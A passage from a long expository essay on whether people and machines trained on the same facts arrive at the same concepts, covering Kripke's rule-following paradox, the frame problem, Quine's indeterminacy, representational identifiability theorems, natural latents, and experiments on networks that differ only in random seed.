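In the 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, Saul Kripke denied that knowing what a word means settles every new case, even in arithmetic, where it seems that it should. He presented the argument as Ludwig Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes, and did not vouch that it was exactly Wittgenstein's.

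Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, sets out the problem. Someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 now has to work out 68 + 57. The answer seems to be 125, but a skeptic suggests that it should be 5, because in the past this person used "+" to mean not plus but "quus". Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, defines that function, written ⊕, as follows:

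x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All the person's earlier answers fit both functions. The person never told themselves what 68 + 57 was, so no past instruction covers the case. Omar's mistake, if he made one, was about emeralds, whereas the skeptic is asking what the person meant, and no observation of the outside world would help to answer that.

Kripke considered several replies to the skeptic. One is that adding means putting two heaps together and counting the result. But the person had only ever counted finitely many heaps, so the skeptic can say that by "count" they meant "quount", which gives 5 when one of the heaps had 57 or more things in it. Another reply is that the person meant plus because they were disposed to answer 125 if asked. But people are also disposed to make mistakes and to give up on numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so what they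 would answer can't settle what the correct answer is. Lewis's reply applies here too. Addition is a more natural function than quaddition, so it is the better candidate for what people mean by "+".

Suppose an engineer teaches a machine "+" by showing it sums of small numbers, and it later gives 5 for 68 + 57. The engineer can't point to any of those examples that the machine got wrong. If the engineer explains the rule in words, the machine has to use examples to interpret those words too.

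Kripke's own answer appeals to other speakers. He concludes, in a passage quoted in a course paper on MIT OpenCourseWare, that a single individual considered alone can't be said to mean anything. On his account, we say that a child means plus when the child's answers agree with those of other speakers, who correct answers that differ. Wright (1984) accepts that a community can provide a thin standard of correctness. But Wright argues that a community can't explain how a word's meaning extends to cases nobody has considered any better than a lone speaker can, because its members have also added only finitely many numbers.

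Correction is still very useful in practice. Once the machine has answered 5, someone can object and retrain it. But the correction comes after the mistake, which is too late if the machine was calculating a drug dose.

### The step from premises to conclusion

Deduction may look like the one place where facts do force a conclusion. Lewis Carroll questioned even this in 1895. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the two characters discuss a step in Euclid's geometry:

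- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle each equal a third line.
- (Z) Those two sides equal each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept it. Achilles asks him to grant a further statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, has Achilles write it in his notebook, and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles now needs him to grant D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D as well, and still doesn't accept Z. Months later Achilles is still adding statements to his notebook, which is nearly full.

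Achilles's mistake is to treat the step from premises to conclusion as one more fact. However many statements someone accepts, drawing a conclusion from them is a separate act. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in *What the tortoise said to achilles* on Fandom's Paradox wiki, took the lesson to be that learning to infer "is learning to do something". For example, a computer file may contain "accidents slow traffic" and "there was an accident", but no conclusion will appear until a program processes the file, even if someone adds the sentence "draw the conclusion" to it.

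This gap is the easiest to close for a machine. Engineers can write a program that takes the step from A and B to Z every time, and programs that check mathematical proofs do this. When people and such a program accept the same explicit rules and premises, the people should also accept its conclusions. But most everyday conclusions, including the one about traffic after an accident, don't follow by explicit rules from premises that anyone has written down.

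### Finding the facts that matter

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to make a computer reason about actions using formal logic. In one of their examples, a person looks up a telephone number and then dials it. They couldn't prove from their statements that the call would succeed, because nothing in them implied that the person still had a telephone after looking up the number. They had to add that as a separate assumption. A programmer might need a statement for each combination of an action and a fact that might change, so a hundred kinds of action and a thousand facts could require 100,000 statements, nearly all of them specifying that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

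McCarthy (1987), in *The Frame Problem Today*, defined the frame problem as how to avoid having to state everything that an action doesn't change. Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, shows that an obvious remedy, assuming that an action changes only what its description mentions, can produce false conclusions. If someone carries a plate with a turkey sandwich to the table, and the description mentions only the plate, a computer that assumes this will conclude that the turkey is still in the kitchen.

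Daniel Dennett used the name "frame problem" for a broader problem, which he illustrated with three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. It pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knew this but never worked out what it implied for its plan. Its designers then build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the color of the walls. The third robot can identify irrelevant implications and ignore them. The bomb explodes while this robot is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore.

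More knowledge wouldn't have saved these robots. Dennett supposes that the second one knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to find that fact among all the others in time. Dennett therefore denies that the frame problem is just the problem of induction, which grue illustrates. A learner with Ruth's excellent priors could still fail to think of the right fact at the right moment.

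People work out what follows from a set of facts so easily that they rarely notice doing it. McCarthy described a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a small rowboat. Someone suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, this person replies that it doesn't rule one out either. Anyone used to puzzles assumes there is no bridge, helicopter or leak in the boat, but would drop any of these assumptions if told otherwise. A listener who infers slow traffic from an accident likewise drops that conclusion after learning that the highway was closed that day. In ordinary deductive logic, by contrast, adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

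The robots' trouble came partly from their method. *Global workspace beats frame problem* (Conscious Entities, 2010) discusses work by Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars, who note that the original problem arose in systems that could reach conclusions only by formal logic. A language model passes every token through the same layers, however many facts its weights reflect, so it doesn't go through its knowledge one fact at a time and never gets stuck proving things about the walls. It can still respond to the wrong facts. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) defines the frame problem as the problem of explaining how a system can be sensitive to relevance that depends on context. To draw the same inferences as people, a model also has to treat the same things as relevant.

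### Know-how that nobody states

John Searle argued that speakers can never state everything relevant in an instruction. *The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) quotes his example of ordering a steak with fried potatoes in a restaurant. Searle takes it for granted that the waiter won't deliver the meal to his house, encase the steak in concrete or stuff it into his pockets, although the order rules out none of this. He also compares "cut the grass" with "cut the cake". "Cut" has the same meaning in both, but someone who stabs the lawn with a knife or runs over the cake with a lawnmower has not done what the speaker asked.

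A customer ordering steak could add "on a plate, at this table", but the order would still assume that the plate is not the size of a coin or placed upside down on the steak. François Recanati explains that every sentence relies on an indefinite number of such assumptions, and that any words added to state them rely on further assumptions. Searle had earlier held that a person can put anything they can mean into a fully explicit sentence. Recanati argues that this principle, on its most natural reading, conflicts with the steak and cake examples.

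Some of the things people leave unstated are beliefs, which a machine could learn as facts. In *The Background*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Intentionality*, Searle gives the example of a man who intends to run for President of the United States. The man would normally believe that the country holds elections. He could perhaps lack any one belief of this kind, but he could not have formed the intention without some network of related beliefs and desires. Searle thought that other unstated things are not beliefs. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, he holds that understanding also requires skills that don't reduce to rules or work as representations. *Two kinds of knowledge about truth conditions* discusses Searle's sentence "Bill opened the sun", which is grammatical and uses familiar words but has no clear meaning because nobody knows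 what opening the sun would involve.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus made a similar claim about common sense in general. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for years may learn what typical ones do and how to respond in a vast number of particular cases, without ever forming a theory of them. If so, programmers who tried to write common sense down as facts and rules were attempting something impossible.

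This is a strong argument against lists of facts, but a network learns from examples instead. A language model's training text uses "cut" in countless sentences about lawns, cakes, hair and budgets, so the model can learn what people do in each case without anyone stating it. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that networks might succeed for this reason where rules had failed, but they doubted that a network would generalize as people do unless it had a similar size, structure and starting point to the human brain. They added that to learn humanlike associations from its own experience, a network would also need our needs and emotions and a body that could get hurt. Today's language models have none of these, yet the best ones answered nearly all of Kelly and colleagues' easy questions correctly on a single try. A good deal of common sense evidently doesn't require a humanlike body, though a body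 may still matter for what people know from handling things and never put into words.

### What else could produce agreement

People face the same gaps and still mostly agree, so these arguments don't show that people and machines will disagree. No observation has ruled out that emeralds are "grue" (green if first observed before some future date, and blue otherwise), yet almost nobody expects blue ones. Children who have added only small numbers later add large ones the same way their teachers do. The arguments do show that when two learners agree about new cases, something besides their shared facts must explain it. For people, the likely explanation is that they have similar brains, senses and needs, and have spent years correcting one another.

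A machine's inductive bias, which comes from its design and training, could partly explain which conclusions it draws from the facts. This bias applies to every new case, including those nobody has thought of. But nobody has shown that it leads machines to rank hypotheses as people would, and even networks with the same design and training data can differ on unfamiliar cases.

Human text records people's conclusions as well as facts, so it could supply much of what the facts leave open. A model can learn from it which similarities people care about and what they do when asked to cut a cake. Text is likely to help least in situations so new that people have not written about anything like them.

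Engineers can also program some inference steps directly, as they do for addition and proof checking. Where this works, it gives much stronger assurance than any number of examples, but nobody knows how to do it for the inferences involved in a restaurant order.

People can correct a machine through fine-tuning or by explaining what they meant, much as they correct a child. But this corrects only the differences that someone has noticed. Omar never gave a wrong answer before t, so no teacher would have had reason to correct him.

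## Same predictions, different concepts

Omar's strange view of emeralds would become apparent at date t, but the philosopher W. V. Quine was interested in differences that no observation could ever reveal. In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, Quine (1975) wrote of "alternative hypothetical substructures that would surface in the same observable ways". Two people could agree about everything that anyone will ever see and still explain it by different unseen things.

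In Quine's best-known example, a linguist visits a community whose language no outsider knows and hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "rabbit stage", meaning a brief slice of a rabbit's life, fits the sightings just as well, because a rabbit stage is in view whenever a rabbit is. The linguist might try to decide between them by pointing twice and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, since one rabbit has many stages. But the linguist first has to translate "is the same as", and a colleague who prefers "rabbit stage" can translate that phrase as "belongs to the same series as", so every answer fits both translations.

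People hunting rabbits would not notice a difference in concepts that leaves their predictions the same. Such a difference can matter more when people give instructions, because they usually ask for a state of the world, such as a clear road, rather than for particular observations. Mathematicians have worked out some conditions under which two systems that make the same predictions must also have matching internals.

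### When equal predictions fix the representations

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues analyze a family of models that includes language models and many image classifiers. A model in this family turns its input x, such as "There was an accident on the highway and traffic was", into a list of M numbers, f(x), called an embedding. It also has a list of M numbers, g(y), for every possible output y, such as the token "slow". To score an output, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, which gives f(x)·g(y). It then turns the scores into probabilities:

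p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ over y′ of exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

Different lists can produce the same scores. If another model doubles the first number in every f(x) and halves the first number in every g(y), the products and probabilities stay the same. More generally, an engineer could apply any invertible linear map to the embeddings, such as a rotation or a stretch, and cancel its effect with a matching map on the output lists.

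The linear identifiability theorem, which several groups proved in slightly different forms, shows that no other differences are possible if two models give exactly equal probabilities to every output for every input. It requires a diversity condition: the embeddings must point in enough different directions to span all M dimensions, and so must the differences between output lists. The proof starts by comparing each output with a reference output y₀:

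ln p(y | x) − ln p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Under the diversity condition, there are M outputs whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. These differences give M equations for the M unknown numbers in f(x), so the probabilities and the output lists together determine the embedding. If a second model has the same probabilities, its equations have the same left-hand sides and differ only in the output lists. A single linear map therefore converts its embeddings into the first model's for every input.

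The condition requires more outputs than dimensions, and large language models can easily meet it. The largest K2-Horizon model, for example, has 250,624 possible output tokens and 6,144 dimensions.

An invertible linear map can distort distances, but it keeps flat boundaries flat. If a flat boundary separates sentences about delays from other sentences in one model's embeddings, a flat boundary also separates them in the other model's embeddings. Researchers often look for concepts in networks by searching for such boundaries, so two models with identical predictions would share every concept this method can find in their embeddings.

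The theorem covers only the last representation before the output, and it requires both models to have the same outputs and the same M. No similar result exists for the earlier layers. The theorem also doesn't apply to a person, because nobody can write down a person's expectations in this form.

### When predictions are only nearly equal

Separately trained models almost never produce exactly equal probabilities, even if they learned from the same data. Nielsen and colleagues show that whether nearly equal predictions imply nearly matching representations depends on how one measures closeness.

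The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given input x, the divergence of p′ from p is

D(p ‖ p′) = Σ over y of p(y | x) · ln[p(y | x) / p′(y | x)],

and researchers average it over inputs. It is zero when the two distributions are equal, and large when p′ gives very little probability to something that p considers likely. Training a language model to predict text amounts to reducing this quantity, with p as the process that produced the text.

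Each term in the divergence has the weight p(y | x), so unlikely outputs contribute little to it. Suppose one model gives the token "purple" a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion. These probabilities differ by a factor of a million, but that term adds only about 0.00001 to the divergence. But the equations that determine the embeddings use logarithms of probabilities, where a factor of a million is a big difference.

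Nielsen and colleagues use this to construct two models with almost the same predictions and very different representations. Their simplest case is an image classifier with M = 2, so each photograph's embedding is a point on a plane and each label has an arrow on the same plane. The arrows all have length ρ and point in different directions. Photographs of trucks cluster around the "truck" arrow, photographs of ships around the "ship" arrow, and so on.

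The other model has the same arrows, but the labels are shuffled among them and each cluster moves with its label. Trucks may now be next to horses instead of ships. For a suitable shuffle, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Lengthening all the arrows in both models, without moving the embeddings, widens the gap between each photograph's score for its own label and its scores for the others. The wrong labels become so improbable that the two models' predictions are nearly identical.

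In a simulation, lengthening the arrows from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the two sets of embeddings never rose above 0.001, though it would be 1 if one set were a linear map of the other. So even an arbitrarily small divergence can't guarantee similar representations.

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar when they trained real classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Trucks were always next to automobiles in the networks' embeddings, but in one training run they lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two networks performed about equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55.

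This is weaker evidence than the construction. The divergence between the two trained networks was about 1.1, so their predictions were not especially close. They also had to fit ten categories into two dimensions, where a cluster has only two neighbors. Practical networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Still, the example illustrates how a hidden difference could show up on unclear images. A category's neighbors tend to be the network's next guesses, so two networks that agree about clear pictures of trucks might disagree about a truck half hidden in fog.

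### Measures that do give a bound

Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance, based mainly on how much the difference between two models' rescaled log-probabilities varies across inputs and across labels. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the models' representations is at most 2Mε on a scale from 0 to 1, where M is the number of dimensions in the representations. The bound is useful only if ε is below 1/(2M). This threshold is 0.25 for the CIFAR-10 networks, but the distance between the two networks above was about 1.55. For a model with 6,144 dimensions, the threshold is about 0.00008.

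Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove a similar guarantee for a simpler measure. They compare the models' logits, the scores before the model turns them into probabilities, and take the root mean square of the difference. They also ask whether a small KL divergence could ensure a small logit distance. It can if both models give every output a probability of at least τ, where τ is less than 1/3:

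(logit distance)² ≤ [4(ln τ)² / τ] × KL divergence.

With 250,624 tokens, τ is at most 1/250,624, so the factor in brackets is at least 155 million. Even with a divergence of one millionth, the bound would then allow a squared logit distance of 155, so it guarantees almost nothing in practice.

This affects distillation, in which engineers train a "student" network to imitate a "teacher", usually by reducing the KL divergence between their outputs. In experiments on images labeled with visual attributes, Nielsen and colleagues found that a student trained this way could match the teacher's predictions but lose its concepts, in that flat boundaries no longer separated the attributes. Students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved the concepts much better. Engineers can use this method to pass concepts from one network to another, but not from a person to a network, because they can't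 read a person's logits.

Networks may also become more alike without any such effort. In the 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues trained up to 20 networks of each size to sort points on a plane by their angle. Networks with wider layers, from 16 up to 256 units, were closer to each other on the stricter distance and had more similar representations. This was a toy task, but the result fits other experiments in which separately trained networks developed similar representations. The inductive biases of large networks may therefore make them similar, even though equal performance can't guarantee it.

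### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis would extend this similarity to people. John Wentworth, who thinks the hypothesis is more likely to be true than Yudkowsky does, divides it into two parts in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, his introduction to a research project on it. The first is that, for most systems, only a small summary of their details matters far away. For example, a driver five miles behind an overturned truck is affected by how many lanes it blocks and for how long, but not by the shape of each dent. The second is that many different kinds of minds will learn to use roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people typically use.

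If this is true, a person and an AI could share the concept of a blocked lane even if their designs have little in common. Wentworth presents the hypothesis as an empirical claim that needs testing. *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of this research program, distinguishes the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from a particular mathematical description of those abstractions, so the claim could be right even if the description is wrong.

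### When one agent's concept must translate into another's

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem that makes part of the idea exact. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as the pictures from two traffic cameras. Each model also contains a latent variable (Λ for Alice, Λ′ for Bob), an unobserved quantity that explains the observations. The theorem concerns two properties that a latent variable may have.

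Mediation means that the latent variable explains everything the two observations have in common. Once its value is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out the latent variable, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas that has settled in a container nearly has both properties. Measuring any fair-sized portion of the gas gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one portion give almost no information about those in a distant portion. A bicycle's color in a photograph is redundant, because many small patches show it, but it may not mediate. The patches could also share a blur from a shaky camera, which the color doesn't explain.

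Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable with both properties "natural". Suppose that Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to the observations, and that Alice's latent variable Λ and Bob's latent variable Λ′ both mediate. Alice doesn't know which latent variable Bob uses, but she wants to be sure that anyone who knew the value of Λ′ could work out the value of Λ. The theorem shows that she can be sure exactly when Λ is natural.

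Naturalness is enough for the following reason. Given any value of Bob's latent variable Λ′, X₁ and X₂ are independent because Λ′ mediates between them, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But redundancy makes these two quantities always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so each value of Λ′ goes with a single value of Λ.

Naturalness is also necessary, because Bob might use either observation as his latent variable. X₁ mediates trivially, since X₂ gives no further information about X₁ once X₁ is known, and X₂ mediates for the same reason. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so Λ must satisfy redundancy, meaning that it is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂.

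The theorem tolerates small errors in the two properties. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does it again. The two results nearly always match unless the coin is close to fair. Someone who has seen the second thousand flips has, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

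### One shared bit, and one unreliable copy

Suppose two cameras watch a highway that is equally likely to be open or closed. Each camera correctly records whether the highway is open and whether a bird is sitting on that camera. The birds come and go independently. Both records then contain the same single bit, the state of the highway, and each adds its own noise.

This shared bit is a natural latent variable. Anyone can read it from either record, and once it is known, all that remains in each record is a bird unrelated to the one in the other record. Any latent variable Bob uses to explain the connection between the records must determine whether the road is open. That variable could be the whole of one record, including the bird.

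Now suppose there are no birds and the cameras are less reliable. The north camera reports "open" or "closed" equally often, and the south camera agrees with it 90 percent of the time. Alice takes the north camera's report to be the true state of the road and blames every mismatch on the south camera. Bob does the reverse. They agree on the probability of each combination of reports: 45 percent for each of the two matches and 5 percent for each of the two mismatches.

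Both latent variables mediate, but neither is redundant, and neither is a function of the other. Someone who knows Alice's still has this much uncertainty about Bob's:

H(X₂ | X₁) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

*Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"*, a 2026 post that connects natural latents to older work in information theory, describes a third way to explain such reports. In this model, both cameras report the same hidden fair bit, and each independently gets it wrong about 5.3 percent of the time. Dana, who uses this model, predicts the same four percentages.

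One evening the north camera reports "open" and the south camera reports "closed". Alice concludes that the road is open, Bob concludes that it is closed, and Dana considers both equally likely. They have the same reports and have always made the same predictions about reports, but they would give a driver different advice. They could settle this by looking at the road, but that would add an observation about which their predictions had always differed. The theorem covers only observations about which the agents' predictions already agree.

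### How often natural latent variables exist

A little noise can destroy an exact natural latent variable. *Two Classical Answers* shows this with two identical copies of a fair bit. If one copy is replaced with a random bit 1 percent of the time, the information someone could extract with certainty from either copy alone falls from 1 bit to 0. The mutual information, which measures how much one copy reveals about the other on average, falls only to 0.955 bits. Real observations nearly always contain some noise, so in practice the guarantee has to rely on approximate natural latent variables.

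*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, the next post in the same series, calculates how good an approximation can be when the observations are Gaussian (bell-curve) distributed. Alice and Bob watch one room through different cameras. Part of any concept that explains everything their views have in common can't be worked out from one view alone. This missing part grows toward half a bit as the views become more alike, and disappears only when they are identical.

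A loss of half a bit is small if the concept contains twenty bits. Allowing the concept to leave a little of the agreement unexplained can also reduce the loss. In one example, leaving 7 percent unexplained reduced it by 40 percent. So the result rules out a perfect match between different viewpoints, but it allows a good match where the views overlap strongly. The *Introduction* to the series says that the real world is not even approximately Gaussian.

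Wentworth and Lorell's theorem covers latent variables that the observations determine, at least approximately. They thought they had proved that any approximately natural variable with some randomness in it could be replaced by one of these. An update to the online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in that proof, so the question remains open.

### Predictions that agree only roughly

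The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but assumes that Alice and Bob give exactly the same probabilities to the observations. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post from the same research program, shows what can go wrong without that assumption. In its example, a million-bit message goes into a communication line. Alice is almost certain that the same message comes out, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

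As with the shuffled labels, a small divergence between predictions can accompany a large difference in concepts. The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, tiny next to a million-bit message. But Alice's natural latent variable contains a million bits, because for her the input and output share the whole message, while Bob's is empty, because for him they share practically nothing. A longer message and a smaller probability would make the contrast even greater.

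One reader objected that Alice and Bob naturally use different concepts because they believe very different things about the line. The reader doubted that two systems with slightly different training data, or a language model and a person, would differ in that way. The objection seems reasonable, but it implies that KL divergence is a poor measure of whether two agents are similar enough to share concepts.

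Other mathematical descriptions of a world model are more robust. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies models that have hidden states, receive actions and produce observations. In the most general case, two models can behave identically without reducing, even approximately, to a common simplest model. But linear models represent their state as a vector and update it by linear maps, and if two of these behave almost alike and neither uses more dimensions than it needs, both map onto a common model with a small error. Cifuentes proves a similar result, under some further conditions, for models whose hidden state contains no information about the future beyond what past observations reveal.

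These results would support convergence between AI systems if networks contain world models of either kind. Cifuentes notes that experiments have found partial evidence of the predictive kind in networks, but that nobody has yet found the linear kind. Whether human brains contain anything similar is a separate question.

### From a possible translation to a shared concept

The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂. Suppose Alice compares the north camera with the south camera, while Bob compares mornings with evenings. A latent variable that explains what Bob's mornings and evenings have in common may not explain what the two cameras have in common, so the guarantee doesn't apply. People naturally divide a street into cars, lanes and pedestrians, but it isn't obvious that a network does the same.

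Some concepts that people care about may not be natural latent variables. Evidence that a road is blocked appears in the camera pictures, the line of cars and the radio reports, but whether a driver was at fault may depend on one glance at a phone that left no other trace. An instruction that mentions fault could then rely on a concept that the theorem doesn't cover.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee a shared concept. If Bob's latent variable is the complete picture from the north camera, and the picture shows that the road is closed, then "closed" is a function of his latent variable, but Bob may never have worked out that the road is closed. Similarly, Dennett's robot knew that the bomb was on its wagon but never drew the relevant conclusion.

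The match is closer when both agents use natural latent variables, because each agent's variable then determines the other's. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a system with limited capacity would tend to use a natural latent variable, because it contains the least information that still explains the connection between the observations. They also point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. A baby who seriously considered rabbit stages and every other possible meaning would need far more, so babies must mostly narrow down the candidate meanings before they hear the word. This suggests that human concepts converge strongly, though babies also share a brain design with the people who teach them.

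Two agents with matching concepts still have to find out which words or internal states refer to which concepts. For example, whether a road is closed might be computable from a network's representation, but only with a function so complicated that no engineer ever finds it. Training the network to report the answer honestly is a separate problem.

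## Experiments that train different learners on the same data

Researchers can train several neural networks on identical data, varying either their design or only their random starting point, and then test them on cases the data leave open. If the networks give different answers, the data alone can't have determined those answers.

A network usually starts training with random weights and sees its examples in random order. Both depend on a number called the seed. Two networks can have the same design, training method and training examples, and differ only in their seeds.

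### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer that chose the answer.

On new sentence pairs of the same kind as the training pairs, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and two copies gave the same answer to 93 percent of the pairs on average. But a network can do well on such pairs by assuming that a sentence follows from another whenever all its words appear in the other, because it usually does. This shortcut fails when the subject and object trade places, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like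 this one, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent and averaged 19 percent, although guessing would have given 50 percent.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same copies. One group used syntax and did fairly well on the misleading pairs, while the rest treated a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words. The two groups scored nearly the same on the ordinary test.

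The copies also made some of the same mistakes. "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply "The senators helped the managers", but no copy got more than 4 percent of such pairs right. Agreement among networks therefore isn't evidence that they agree with people.

McCoy and colleagues contrast the copies of BERT with children, who, according to the linguist Noam Chomsky, arrive at similar grammars despite hearing very different sentences. They did not test this claim. They think BERT varies because many settings of its weights fit the training data equally well and its inductive bias is too weak to favor one of them. They suggest either a stronger bias or training data that cover more kinds of sentences.

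### Underspecified training

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in image recognition, medicine and language. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new data from the same source. When copies of a model trained on the same data fail in different ways, this shows that the data did not determine which solution each copy would learn. If the data were misleading instead, so that a bad shortcut fit them best, all the copies should learn that shortcut and fail in the same way.

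A simple model of an epidemic shows how this happens. Each infected person passes on the infection at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. If I people out of N have the infection and S are still susceptible, then

dI/dt = β·I·S/N − I/D.

Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D per day, where D is the number of days people stay infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.35 with D = 10 and β = 0.75 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.25, but about 36 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 6 percent in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting program happened to start.

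Researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. On the standard test, accuracy averaged 75.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, it averaged 19.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two classifiers typically disagreed on 25 percent of ordinary pictures of certain objects, and on 51 percent of pictures that showed the same kinds of objects in unusual settings and positions. For a larger and more accurate network, the figures were 9 and 25 percent, but the copies of that network all started from the same pretrained weights, which probably made them more alike.

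Random seeds can also affect what a language model infers about people. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human ratings about equally well. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. Some models therefore relied much more than others on a person's job to guess their gender, and scores on the ordinary test barely predicted which ones.

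### Newer language models

BERT is small by current standards, and researchers rarely repeat such experiments on large models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that even fine-tuning a large model with several seeds is expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides 50 pretraining runs for this purpose, but the largest model has 410 million weights.

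There is some evidence that larger models are more likely to converge on the same predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) uses KL divergence to compare the predictions of models trained with different seeds. The predictions first converged and then diverged, and only those of the larger models converged again late in training. Convergence was more reliable for common words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words. This is less encouraging, because content words carry most of what a sentence says about the world.

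Models that make similar predictions may also differ in ways that appear only when they learn something new. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small networks on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified each city by an arbitrary code and never gave its coordinates. After this training, the networks' average prediction errors were all within 5 percent of one another.

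Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that connect pairs of cities. In every training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The typical network answered 89 percent of new examples of this kind correctly. On examples that mixed the two groups of cities, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent.

The difference came from the networks' internal representations. Adding the true coordinates to these representations raised accuracy on the mixed examples from 17 to 90 percent, while adding shuffled coordinates made no difference. Yang and Park also trained two poor networks to copy a good network's internal states, which raised their accuracy to 28 and 27 percent. Training them to copy the good network's predictions made the predictions more alike but left accuracy at 7 percent. A hidden difference of the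 kind Nielsen and colleagues described therefore changed the networks' later inferences.

The seed also mattered in real language models. Yang and Park trained ten copies of each of two models on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two of the facts. Accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 percent for the model with 160 million weights and from 30 to 54 percent for the one with 410 million. The larger model was more accurate overall, but its copies did not vary less. Two sizes are too few to show a trend, and Yang and Park say they don't know whether the effect persists in much larger models.

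### A network that predicts orbits

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which made accurate predictions possible. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, F = G·m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. This law also applies to more than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law.

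The training data came from ten million simulated solar systems, with the positions of the sun and planets recorded at regular intervals. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins, so that a position became a pair of tokens. A transformer, the type of network most language models use, was trained with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

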